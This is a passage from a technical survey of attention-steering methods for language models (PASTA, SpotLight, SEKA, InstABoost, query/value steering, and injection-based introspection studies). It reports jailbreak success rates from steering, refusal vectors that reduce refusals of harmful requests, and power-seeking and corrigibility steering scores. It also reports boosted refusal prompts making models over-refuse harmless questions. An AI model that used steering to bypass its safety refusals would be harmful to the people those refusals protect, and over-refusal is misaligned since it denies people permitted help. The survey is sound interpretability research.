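- all heads in every layer.

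Steering a single layer or a single head gave variable results, often worse than those of the unsteered model. Steering one head in every layer beat the unsteered model, and steering every head in every layer worked best.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so editing one whole layer and editing one head in every layer both change 32 heads. The difference between their results must come from where those heads are. Head numbers don't correspond across layers, so the second option amounts to picking an arbitrary head in each layer. Editing one head in every layer helped more than editing one whole layer. Venkateswaran and Contractor take this as a sign that information about the instructions is distributed across the model.

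Some of the variation between single layers is probably noise. With 541 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2 points, and the plotted results for Llama all fall within a range of about 12 points. Neither this sweep nor PASTA's tested a band of several neighbouring layers, as knockout maps do. A band around the layers where the model normally reads an instruction might work better than any single layer.

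Steering every head harmed LLaMA-7B under PASTA but gave the best results under SpotLight. A difference in strength could explain this apparent contradiction. PASTA multiplies the marked tokens' weights by 100 relative to the others, which is enough for them to dominate any head that already gives them a few per cent of its attention. SpotLight at its default never raises their share above 10%. Zhang and colleagues varied $r$ in a test of the selected heads, so their result for all heads does not show whether the harm came from steering too many heads or from steering that many too strongly. The studies also used different models and tasks. A gentle boost is therefore a sensible starting point for steering the whole network, and PASTA's factor of 100 should be used only on selected heads.

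### SEKA and AdaSEKA: editing the keys

Software that changes attention scores or weights usually has to store the full table of them. For a prompt of 4,362 tokens, that is 19 million numbers per head. Memory-efficient code such as FlashAttention avoids storing this table by computing attention in small blocks. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore edit the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes any scores. They chose keys over queries because each key belongs to one token, so they can single that token out.

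Their method, SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), first searches each head's keys for directions related to relevance. GPT-4o wrote short contexts, such as "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds", paired with questions. Li and colleagues recorded the key of "capital" in three conditions: with the context alone, after a question that "capital" answers, and after an unrelated question. For each head, they computed the covariance between the keys from the context alone and those from after the matching question. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a ranked list of directions. They kept enough of the top-ranked directions to cover a chosen share of the total of the singular values (70% to 99.8% in their final settings), and built a matrix $P^+$ that projects a key onto them.

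A second matrix, $P^-$, uses the lowest-ranked directions from the unrelated questions. The edited key is

$$k'_j = k_j + \frac{g^+ P^+ k_j + g^- P^- k_j}{2}$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ set the strength. In most of their final settings $g^-$ was zero, and then the edit simply stretches the part of the key that lies along the selected directions. The token's score changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{g^+\, q_i \cdot P^+ k_j}{2\sqrt{d_h}}$$

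Unlike the boosts above, this change depends on the query and can be negative. In the three-token example, C's score of 0 might be the sum of +1 from the selected directions and −1 from the rest of the key. With $g^+ = 2$, the edit doubles the +1, which raises the score to 1 and C's weight from 0.090 to 0.212. If the signs were reversed, the same edit would lower the score to −1 and the weight to 0.035. On Gemma-3-12B, tuning favoured a negative gain in three of the six settings for SEKA and its variant. Describing an edit as a boost therefore requires first checking the attention weights it produces.

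SEKA edits only heads in which relevance clearly changes the keys. For each head, Li and colleagues measure the average distance between a token's key after the matching question and its key after the unrelated one, and they edit the head if this distance exceeds a threshold. In all four sizes of Qwen3 they examined, the largest distances were in the middle and late layers. This fits the factual-recall knockouts, in which information from the subject reached the last token in late layers. But the distance is not adjusted for the length of the key vectors, so a head with long keys exceeds the threshold more easily.

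They did not test the edit layer by layer, but they did test the filter as a whole by replacing the learned directions with random ones. On pronoun changing, Qwen3-4B scored 93.1% without steering, 90.4% with random edits in the heads the filter selected, and 42.0% with random edits in every head, so the filter prevented a lot of damage on that task. It did not help on CounterFact, where Qwen3-14B scored 95.3% with random edits in every head and 86.3% with random edits in only the selected heads. For Gemma-3-12B on BiasBios, tuning set SEKA's threshold to zero, which means editing every head.

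The advantage of learned directions over random ones also depends on the model. On CounterFact, Qwen3-8B scored 39.0% without steering, 96.1% with random directions in filtered heads, and 99.1% with learned ones. Gemma-3-12B scored only 63.1% with random directions but 98.9% with learned ones.

The variant AdaSEKA adapts the edit to each prompt. It stores directions learned from four datasets, with 200 examples from each, and combines them:

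$$k'_j = k_j + g \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m\, U_m U_m^{\top} k_j$$

The columns of $U_m$ are the top directions (typically five) for dataset $m$. The weight $w_m$, which can be negative, measures how well these directions match the query of the prompt's last token in that head. AdaSEKA needs two tuned settings per task, while SEKA needs four.

### How the methods compare

Li and colleagues repeated three of PASTA's four tasks on newer models. They dropped JSON formatting because current models are almost perfect at it. The table gives the results for two of their five models.

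| Model and task | No steering (%) | Asterisks (%) | PASTA (%) | SEKA (%) | AdaSEKA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, BiasBios | 76.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, pronouns | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, CounterFact | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B, BiasBios | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
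| Gemma-3-12B, pronouns | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 97.7 | 96.9 |

The large gains are on CounterFact, where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. On the other tasks, the unsteered models already do well, and just marking text with asterisks sometimes works as well as the more elaborate methods. AdaSEKA has an advantage on CounterFact and BiasBios because two of its four sets of directions come from their training data.

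PASTA's scores in the table are the best of three head selections, and they varied widely depending on the selection. On pronoun changing with Qwen3-4B, PASTA scored 47.2% with heads from its own search, and 55.4% and 95.8% with two sets chosen by SEKA's criterion. On CounterFact with the same model, the heads from PASTA's own search did best, with 97.2% against about 83% for the other two sets. PASTA's search took about two hours, while choosing heads by SEKA's criterion took one to two minutes.

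Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, using IFEval to measure the share of prompts for which a model followed every instruction. SpotLight raised this share by 5 to 11 points, for example from 42% to 51% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 49% to 55% in Qwen2.5 72B. PASTA, steering 75 heads, changed it by −3 to +3 points. In five-turn conversations with instructions only at the start, accuracy dropped by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight.

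They also marked the two relevant passages in questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one text. Llama 3.1 8B's share of exact answers rose from 54% to 59% with SpotLight and did not change with PASTA. For Qwen2.5 72B, both methods raised the share from 61% to 63%.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with PASTA and SpotLight on 15 tasks, using Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table gives the share of answers that showed the intended behaviour, averaged within each type of task.

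| Type of task | Instruction only (%) | PASTA (%) | SpotLight (%) | InstABoost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Jailbreak | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Question answering | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Toxicity | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

InstABoost is the most consistent of the three, but on question answering and toxicity it does no better than the plain instruction. Its clearest lead is on jailbreaks, where success means the model complies with a harmful request. That lead may be weak evidence about attention, because adding a random vector to the model's activations worked even better there (82.5%). The comparison is also uneven, because Guardieiro and colleagues tuned InstABoost and SpotLight on validation data but gave PASTA fixed settings, including $k = 700$, where Zhang and colleagues had used at most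 500.

Li and colleagues measured the costs on Qwen3-8B with prompts averaging 4,362 tokens:

| Method | Time per prompt (s) | Peak memory, 10 prompts at once (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 | 27.6 |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 |

SpotLight increased run time by 3% to 33% in its own paper's tests on shorter prompts. It also uses more memory because it prevents some caching optimisations.

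A fixed boost can be applied without the full table of scores. Appending a number to each key ($B\sqrt{d_h}$ for marked tokens and 0 for the others) and a 1 to each query adds $B$ to the marked scores, provided the code still divides by the original $\sqrt{d_h}$. InstABoost, or PASTA with a fixed $r$, could therefore work with block-by-block code. SpotLight is harder to adapt because its boost depends on the weights the head would have without the boost.

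### What goes wrong at strong settings

A strong boost can make a model follow the instruction and ignore the question. Guardieiro and colleagues told the model to sound sad and then asked it to define art. With a SpotLight target of 0.2, it gave a sad answer about art. At 0.4, it only described its own deep sadness. A judge model rated both answers 1 out of 2 for fluency, but the second got 0 for relevance. With InstABoost at $M = 19$, the answer still got 2 for relevance, though its fluency fell from 2 at $M = 3$ to 1. When Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the methods, they excluded settings with low fluency but set no limit on relevance, which may partly explain SpotLight's weaker results in their comparison.

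The same problem can look like a success when a boosted refusal instruction is tested only on harmful requests, so the tests need harmless ones too. Venkateswaran and Contractor used a system prompt that told models to refuse questions on certain harmful topics, and marked that instruction for boosting. Raising SpotLight's target increased correct refusals, but the models also refused more harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "blow up" on social media. Under PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question.

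A model can also produce the right format with the wrong content. With PASTA, GPT-J wrote valid JSON 91.5% of the time, up from 28.8%, but named the right occupation only 18.6% of the time, down from 25.1%. When PASTA used heads chosen for this task alone, GPT-J wrote valid JSON 85.7% of the time and named the right occupation 79.4% of the time, so the problem came from the choice of heads rather than from boosting attention itself.

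The generated text degrades at extreme settings. With a very high SpotLight target, Qwen2.5 7B answered a question about cryptocurrencies with fragments of a sentence about "the instructions". Zhang and colleagues checked for repetitive text using a fluency score, which measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences, and discarded results that scored below 3.0. One of GPT-J's pronoun results barely passed, with 91.6% accuracy and a fluency of 3.00, compared with 5.91 for the unsteered model. Li and colleagues point out that an empty answer gets a perfect score on the original pronoun metric, since it contains no wrong pronouns. Their replacement also measures how much of the original text is kept.

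Marking too much of the prompt weakens the effect, because attention depends on differences between tokens. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which held the answer. Without steering, the models did worst when that passage was in the middle. Marking roughly passages 5 to 25 for SEKA made them do well there instead, but marking all 30 sometimes made the weakness in the middle slightly worse. Editing only 41 to 48 of Qwen3-8B's 288 sets of keys evened out its performance across positions. PASTA mostly reduced accuracy on this task, whichever passages the researchers marked.

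## How an injected vector shifts attention

The methods in the previous section all require the user to mark text. An injected vector can shift attention without any marking, toward tokens whose keys align with it. For a single head, this effect can be calculated by hand.

### Adding a vector to the query

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector $r$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to one query of a head. The score is a dot product, so the score of token $j$ changes by

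$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

and the new attention weights are

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j e^{\delta_j}}{\sum_n \alpha_n e^{\delta_n}}$$

The second formula is exact for any change in the scores, whatever caused it. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026), for example, uses it to calculate what happens when a key moves to a different position in the text.

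In the three-token example, suppose the added vector changes the scores of A, B and C by −1, 0 and +1.5. The scores then go from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 1.5, and the weights go from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.274, 0.274 and 0.452. C now has the most weight because its key matches the added vector best. B's weight rises slightly, although its score stayed the same, because A's score fell so much.

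Doubling the vector's strength changes the scores by −2, 0 and +3 and gives weights of 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. B's weight therefore rises at the original strength but falls at double strength. A test at one strength does not show whether a token's weight will rise or fall at another. Reversing the vector's sign at the original strength raises A's weight to 0.872.

Luo and colleagues found that on ordinary reasoning and reading tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Query-space steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest of the text, and more often at higher strengths. In one example, a steered model wrote that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt.

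A query edit can affect the head's output only by shifting its attention. When Luo and colleagues removed from the steering vectors the directions that explained just 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared.

### Adding the same vector to every key

Adding a vector to the keys seems like the obvious alternative, but it does nothing if every key receives the same one. The dot product of the query with the new key is

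$$q_i \cdot (k_j + r) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot r$$

The last term is the same for every token $j$, so the softmax cancels it. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *DISCO* as part of a proposition about all three kinds of edit. A vector added to every query shifts attention according to the formula for $\delta_j$. A vector added to every value is added unchanged to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1.

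*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) already proved the result for the keys in a different setting. Some models add a learned constant, called a bias, to every query, key and value. The study replaced these biases with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers in pre-trained language models. The models were very sensitive to changes in the query and value biases. Changing the key biases made a difference only through rounding errors in the softmax.

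A second proposition in *DISCO* covers a vector added at every token to the input of an attention block, after normalisation. This changes the queries, keys and values together. If $r_q$ and $r_k$ are the resulting shifts in the queries and keys, the new dot product has four terms:

$$(q_i + r_q)\cdot(k_j + r_k) = q_i \cdot k_j + r_q \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot r_k + r_q \cdot r_k$$

The last two terms do not depend on $j$, so only $r_q \cdot k_j$ can shift attention. Torop and colleagues conclude that steering the block's input is the same as steering its queries and values at equal strength. Luo and colleagues reach the same result about attention by writing out the four terms.

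### When the shifts in the keys do not cancel

Both derivations assume that every key shifts by exactly the same amount. This assumption fails in three common situations.

**The vector enters the residual stream before normalisation.** Normalisation rescales each token's vector according to its length, so the same addition affects each key differently. Suppose two tokens have residual stream vectors of lengths 10 and 50, and we add a vector of length 10 at right angles to both. After rescaling to length 1, the added part has length 0.71 at the first token and 0.20 at the second, so the first token's key shifts 3.6 times as far. The rest of the first key also shrinks to 71% of its original size, while the rest of the second shrinks only to 98%. These unequal changes alter the differences between keys, which shifts attention.

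**The model uses rotary position encoding (RoPE).** RoPE rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so scores depend on the distance between tokens. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that two identical keys at different distances can get different scores, and that distance alone does not determine which is higher.

The same applies to a vector added to every key before the rotation. Suppose the vector adds 1 to the score at distance zero through one pair of entries, and the model rotates this pair by 1 radian per token. The vector then adds 0.54 at a distance of one token and subtracts 0.99 at three tokens. Pairs that rotate very slowly add almost the same amount at every nearby token, so their effect nearly cancels out.

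**Only some tokens receive the vector.** For example, if an intervention starts with the first generated token, the added term raises or lowers the scores of all generated tokens relative to those of the prompt tokens.

The *DISCO* proof covers keys computed from an already normalised input and leaves out rotary encoding. According to a footnote, the arguments extend to rotary encoding with minor modifications. This is true for a query edit, because the formula for $\delta_j$ still holds if $r$ and $k_j$ stand for the rotated vectors. For keys, the cancellation is exact only if the vector is added after the rotation, but a vector added to the block's input always reaches the keys before the rotation. Torop and colleagues tested two models, both of which use rotary encoding. Steering the input in these models should therefore be close to steering the queries and values together, but not identical.

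### Steering queries and values separately

Torop and colleagues tested their method on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each head, they subtracted the mean query on examples without a behaviour from the mean query on examples with it, and did the same for the values. They compared these edits with seven other places to add a vector. A language model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 1 to 4. The table gives some of the results for Llama. Open-ended answers counted as correct only if they were both true and informative.

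| Vector added to | Power-seeking (1–4) | Corrigibility (1–4) | Truthfulness, multiple choice (%) | Truthfulness, open-ended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.83 | 1.94 | 72.0 | 46.1 |
| Residual stream | 2.49 | 2.78 | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| Attention input | 2.91 | 2.99 | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| Queries | 2.54 | 3.29 | 84.4 | 65.8 |
| Values | 2.98 | 2.93 | 79.0 | 83.1 |
| Queries and values | 3.11 | 3.49 | 84.4 | 80.7 |

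Across both models, steering the queries, the values or both came first in 13 of 16 comparisons. Query steering did best where the prompt already contained the answer, while value steering did much better in the open-ended test. Torop and colleagues suggest that shifting attention can be enough in the multiple-choice test because the correct and incorrect options are both in the text, but they did not test this hypothesis.

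The open-ended score for query steering also does not show that fewer of Llama's answers were true. The share of true answers fell from 80.7% to 71.6%, while the share of informative answers rose from 65.0% to 92.6%.

Queries also tolerated much larger vectors than values. Torop and colleagues increased the strength until more than 3% of answers were ungrammatical or incoherent. When they steered all heads, this limit was 3 to 8 times higher for queries than for values, and the limit for the attention input was close to that for values. The values therefore limit how strongly someone can steer the input, even though the queries could take a much larger shift.

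### Injecting at a single token

When a vector is added to the residual stream at only one token, nothing cancels the shift in that token's key. In the next layer, its score from any later position changes by $q \cdot \Delta k/\sqrt{d_h}$, while the other tokens' scores stay the same. The token gains attention if its new key matches the query better and loses attention if it matches worse. The effect spreads in higher layers because, when other tokens attend to the altered one, some of the change carries into their own keys and values.

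*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured this shift after an injection at layer 41. As the injection got stronger, the last prompt token's attention to the marker that begins the text fell, and its attention to the injected tokens rose. The shift lasted for several layers but gradually faded. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that after an injection at layer 2, all heads in the next layer shifted attention towards the injected sentence.

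Neither sign of the vector is guaranteed to attract attention. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) fine-tuned models to report changes to a single neuron, then shifted that neuron up or down by up to ten standard deviations. Some heads changed their attention to the altered token only when the shift was in one direction. Others responded to both directions, so their attention plotted against the shift formed a U. A key that changes linearly with the shift cannot produce a U, so there must be a nonlinear step between the injection and the key, such as an MLP or the normalisation, which shrinks the token's original content whichever sign the vector has.

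### Ten positions and one vector

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of a single-token injection. They asked whether a model can tell that its activations have changed and where the change occurred. They use "introspection" in a functional sense and make no claim about awareness.

The prompt lists ten words, each with a label, such as "TOKEN 0: assess TOKEN 1: explore". It states that a researcher may have injected a concept at one of the words, and the model must answer with that word's label or "none". The prompt is the same with or without an injection. Zou and colleagues take the highest-scoring of the eleven allowed answers at the first output position. They therefore need no judge model, and the model being tested cannot use its own earlier words as a clue.

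The vector for a concept is the residual stream at the last token of "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, minus the average over many English words. It is scaled to a multiple of the length of the activation it is added to. For each model, every layer was tried with multiples from 1 to 8, and the combination that gave the most correct answers on a separate set of prompts was kept.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
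|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 32 | 48 |
| Injection layer (counted from zero) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of the vector relative to the activation | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Correct position after an injection (%) | 54.5 | 44.3 | 66.0 |
| "None" without an injection (%) | 89.4 | 62.8 | 87.8 |

The accuracies are averages over six versions of the task, with digits, letters or number words as labels, either in order or shuffled. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. Llama often reported an injection when there was none. With shuffled digits, it answered "none" in only 13% of the runs without an injection.

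These injections are very strong. If the vector is at right angles to the original activation, normalisation shrinks the token's own content to between 16% and 32% of its usual size.

### Gate heads

Zou and colleagues first looked at the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. In the middle layers, they could distinguish runs in which the model would name a position from runs in which it would answer "none". The injected position became clear only a few layers later, and it did so quite suddenly, at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma. These layers are between 53% and 67% of the way through the network.

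They then searched the layers just before this point for heads that affect whether the model reports any position at all. They gave each head an on/off switch and trained the switches together so that exactly 32 heads were on, about 3–4% of each model's heads. They call these gate heads. They trained one set for copying the heads' outputs from an injected run into a clean run, and another for copying in the other direction. The two sets share 16 to 18 heads. In both directions, they copied outputs only at the last token.

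| | Qwen3-4B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" in injected runs | 37.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| The same, with clean gate heads | 81.5 | 60.7 | 80.7 |
| A position named in clean runs | 10.6 | 37.2 | 12.2 |
| The same, with injected gate heads | 41.8 | 69.3 | 62.6 |

With clean gate heads, the models answered "none" almost as often as they did with no injection. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects on the validation data.

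### Router heads

To find the heads that determine which position the model names, Zou and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output from the clean run. Most replacements made almost no difference. The largest drops in accuracy came from replacing two heads in Qwen, one in Llama and two in Gemma, in the layer of each model where the position became clear. They call these router heads.

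After an injection, the router heads' attention moves to the token right after the injected one, which in this prompt is usually the next "TOKEN". This is probably because the injection happens near the bottom of the network, which leaves many layers for information from the injected token to reach the following one before the router heads act. Measuring attention only to the injected token would miss most of this shift.

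Zou and colleagues tested whether the attention itself matters. They injected a vector at one position and set the router heads so that 100% of their attention from the last token of the prompt went to the token after a different position.

| Answer | Qwen3-4B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position the router heads were made to read | 63.2 | 70.0 | 36.0 |
| The injected position | 1.6 | 3.9 | 27.6 |
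| Another position | 2.3 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| None | 32.9 | 17.9 | 30.8 |

In Qwen and Llama, changing attention in one or two heads was enough to change most answers. No vector had been injected at the new position, so the heads must have copied something that identifies the position or its label, not a trace of the injection. The effect was weaker in Gemma. With ordered digits, its answer was still the injected position more often (46.7%) than the new one (35.5%), so other heads probably also carry the location.

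In a further test, Zou and colleagues started from a clean run and copied in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models' answers matched the injection position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the one from the gate heads' run in only 3–5%.

Location information alone was not enough. In injected runs with clean gate heads, the rate of "none" was still 54–76% with injected router outputs, compared with 24–38% when nothing was changed. But the division between gate and router heads is not perfect, since replacing only the router outputs in an injected run with clean ones also raised the rate of "none" by 6 to 14 points.

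### Does the key or the query change the score?

By the middle layers, an injection at one token can have changed both the keys of earlier tokens and the query at the last one. Zou and colleagues split the change in a token's score into two parts:

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\Delta k_t \cdot q' + k_t \cdot \Delta q}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $k_t$ is the key in the clean run, $q'$ is the query in the injected run, and $\Delta$ marks the difference between the runs. The first part comes from the changed keys and the second from the changed query. The equation is exact because it uses the keys and queries after the rotary encoding. They then subtracted each part from the gate heads' scores in injected runs and let the model finish its answer. The table gives the share of correct positions for 100 concepts that the models locate well, with ordered digits as labels.

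| | Qwen3-4B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 48.3 | 69.3 | 83.7 |
| Without the query part | 43.6 | 67.3 | 83.1 |
| Without the key part | 32.1 | 65.4 | 58.2 |

The key part mattered more in every model, although the two parts were of similar size over the whole prompt. The query part was spread thinly over many tokens, while the key part made a bigger difference between the ten candidate positions. The key part also includes the effect of both changes together. That effect is not negligible in Gemma, where the query changed by about a quarter of its length.

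Even without the key part, the models were right far more often than chance, so much of the gate heads' effect must come from what they copy. When Zou and colleagues subtracted the changed values' contribution from the gate heads' outputs, accuracy fell to 4.4% in Qwen, 54.3% in Llama and 13.9% in Gemma. These figures somewhat overstate the role of the values, because the subtraction also removes anything the attention shift caused the heads to copy from the changed values. Freezing the attention weights separates the effects of the values and the attention shift more cleanly.

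### Why the models locate some concepts better than others

At the same layer and strength, the models located some concepts far more reliably than others. Zou and colleagues compared the 100 well-located concepts with 100 poorly located ones, for which accuracy was 1.7% in Qwen, 21.0% in Llama and 18.3% in Gemma.

How much a changed key contributes to the score depends on the size of the change and how well it aligns with the query. To separate these two factors, a singular value decomposition was used to split the key changes at the ten tokens after the candidates into independent components. The largest component accounted for 65–81% of the heads' response. The table gives the averages for the well-located concepts divided by those for the others.

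| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the key change | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Projection of the query onto the key change | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Score change at the correct token | 5.31 | 1.76 | 2.34 |

The queries had nearly the same length in both groups, so the difference in projection comes mainly from their direction. In Qwen, the changed keys raised the correct token's score by an average of 1.70 points for the well-located concepts and 0.32 for the others. An extra 1.70 points multiplies a token's weight by 5.5 relative to an unchanged token, while an extra 0.32 multiplies it by 1.4.

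The ratio in Qwen's last row is much larger than the product of the first two because the response also occurred at the correct token more consistently for the well-located concepts. For the other concepts, the response was spread over several positions or varied in sign.

Two vectors of equal length at the same layer can therefore have very different effects on the heads that matter. Averaging over all heads can hide this difference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* averaged over every head in a layer and found a similar shift of attention for the 20 concepts its model detected most often and the 20 it detected least often. Zou and colleagues found the difference in a small, selected group of heads.

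### Controls and limits

Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors rarely led the models to the correct position, which suggests that a large disturbance alone is not enough to attract attention. Zou and colleagues injected 600 random directions into each model, for a total of 180,000 trials. Qwen named the correct position in 0.8% of trials, Llama in 6.7% and Gemma in none. The models reported an injection about as often as they did when there was none. In another control, Zou and colleagues replaced a candidate word in the prompt with the concept's name, without injecting anything. The models picked that position in 1–11% of trials, so an odd word in the list does not explain the results.

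Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the content of the injection rather than simply detecting an anomaly. However, their comparison with random vectors favours the concept vectors. The researchers chose the layer and strength to suit concepts, and took the test concepts from the 300 that did best in a search through the vocabulary. They did not search for random directions that work, or tune the settings for them. Still, even the poorly located concepts did better than random vectors, clearly so in Llama and Gemma. That comparison is not entirely neutral either, because those concepts came from the 3,000 words that had passed a first round of screening.

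For the same reason, accuracies from other studies may not be comparable. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects a vector into every word of one sentence in the 64-layer OLMo 3 32B, and some of its comparisons pool equal numbers of concept and random vectors.

The gate-and-router study injected vectors at only one layer and one strength per model, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. It did not examine how the MLPs process the signal at each token. The same heads may not be involved when a model describes an injection in its own words. The link between alignment and accuracy is also only a correlation. To test whether it is causal, an experimenter would have to rotate the key changes towards or away from the query without changing their size, then check whether accuracy changes accordingly.

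## Testing whether the effect runs through attention patterns or through values

Adding a vector to the residual stream can change where later heads attend, the values they copy, or both. Subtracting the contribution of the changed values, as Zou and colleagues did with their gate heads, doesn't fully separate the two effects. A cleaner test keeps the vector in place but fixes either the attention weights or the values at what they were without steering.

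### The freezing test

Let $\alpha$ and $v$ be a head's attention weights and values without the vector, and $\alpha'$ and $v'$ the same quantities with it. The change in the head's output has three parts:

$$\sum_j \left(\alpha'_{ij} v'_j - \alpha_{ij} v_j\right) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}(v'_j - v_j) + \sum_j (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\,v_j + \sum_j (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})(v'_j - v_j)$$

Freezing the attention weights leaves only the part of the effect due to changes in the values, and freezing the values leaves only the part due to changes in the weights. A third part appears only when both change. It is zero when every value shifts by the same amount, because the changes in the weights sum to zero.

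In the earlier three-token example, adding a vector changed the scores of A, B and C by −1, 0 and +1.5. Suppose their values, measured along one direction, are 1, 0 and 3, and the vector also adds 2 to each.

| Attention weights | Values | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Unsteered | 0.94 |
| Unsteered | Steered | 2.94 |
| Steered | Unsteered | 1.63 |
| Steered | Steered | 3.63 |

The vector raises the output by 2.69. With the weights frozen, 2.00 of that remains (74%), and with the values frozen, 0.69 remains (26%).

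In a full model that is generating text, the test runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the text so far without the vector, and store the attention weights of every head in every layer.
2. Run it on the same text with the vector, and overwrite the weights with the stored ones.
3. Take the next token from this second run, add it to the text, and return to step 1.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with stored values in place of stored weights.
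5. Compare the behaviour in both frozen runs with the unsteered model and the fully steered one.

The stored attention weights come from an unsteered run on text that the steered model wrote. If the vector has already caused the model to write "I cannot", those words are part of the unsteered run's input and affect its attention weights. The test therefore blocks the vector's direct effect on attention but not its indirect effect through earlier output.

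The effects that remain in the two frozen runs may not add up to 100%, because the vector reaches the MLPs and the final output without passing through any head, and changing one layer's attention alters the values in the next.

Removing a whole attention head takes away both its pattern and its values, so this kind of test can't show which of the two an effect runs through. In *Steering Awareness*, for example, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to report injected vectors and found that removing heads from Gemma 2 9B barely changed how often the model detected the vectors.

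### A refusal vector with frozen attention

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, ran the freezing test on vectors that control refusal. They changed the residual stream at every token of the prompt and the response, starting at one layer per model: layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. Adding the vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. They tested each direction on 100 prompts.

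The table shows by how many percentage points each intervention reduced the steered result. The first number in each pair is for harmless requests and the second for harmful ones.

| Intervention during steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 3 / 6 | 11 / 15 | 5 / 13 | 8.83 |
| Values frozen | 57 / 74 | 96 / 60 | 47 / 50 | 64.00 |
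| Vector's direct effect on values removed | 35 / 60 | 86 / 38 | 17 / 46 | 47.00 |
| Vector's direct effect on MLPs removed | 29 / 23 | 50 / 76 | 60 / 33 | 45.17 |

The 8.83 is a difference between two rates, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as a percentage drop in performance. On average, freezing the attention weights removed about 10% of the change that the vector had made, and freezing the values removed about 72%.

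With 100 prompts, the standard error of a rate near 80% is 4 points, so the losses of 3 and 6 points in Gemma could be due to chance. The losses of 15 and 13 points on harmful requests in the other two models are less likely to be due to chance, so attention patterns probably carry a small part of the effect in those models.

The narrower interventions in the last two rows remove the added vector itself from the input to the value matrices or the MLPs, but leave what earlier heads and MLPs have already computed from it. In Llama, the two losses add up to more than the vector's whole effect (136 points against 97 for harmless requests, and 114 against 83 for harmful ones), so the routes must overlap. For example, an MLP can process what a head has copied.

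The value-frozen result has a weakness, because the scoring counts a garbled answer as lost steering. A garbled answer contains neither the stock phrases that count as refusing a harmless request nor the content that a judge model would call unsafe. Freezing the values puts unsteered values into a steered residual stream, which might garble the text. A fluency score for each frozen run would show whether it does. The narrower removal in the third row disturbs the model less and still lowered the score by 47 points, which supports the view that the effect runs through values.

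### What the heads copy from the vector

Cheng and colleagues also worked out algebraically what an added vector contributes through a head's values. For a vector $s$ added at strength $\lambda$ to every token of a model with RMSNorm, a head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha'_{ij}\,c_j\,(x_j \odot \gamma)\,W_V W_O + \lambda \Big(\sum_j \alpha'_{ij}\,c_j\Big)(s \odot \gamma)\,W_V W_O$$

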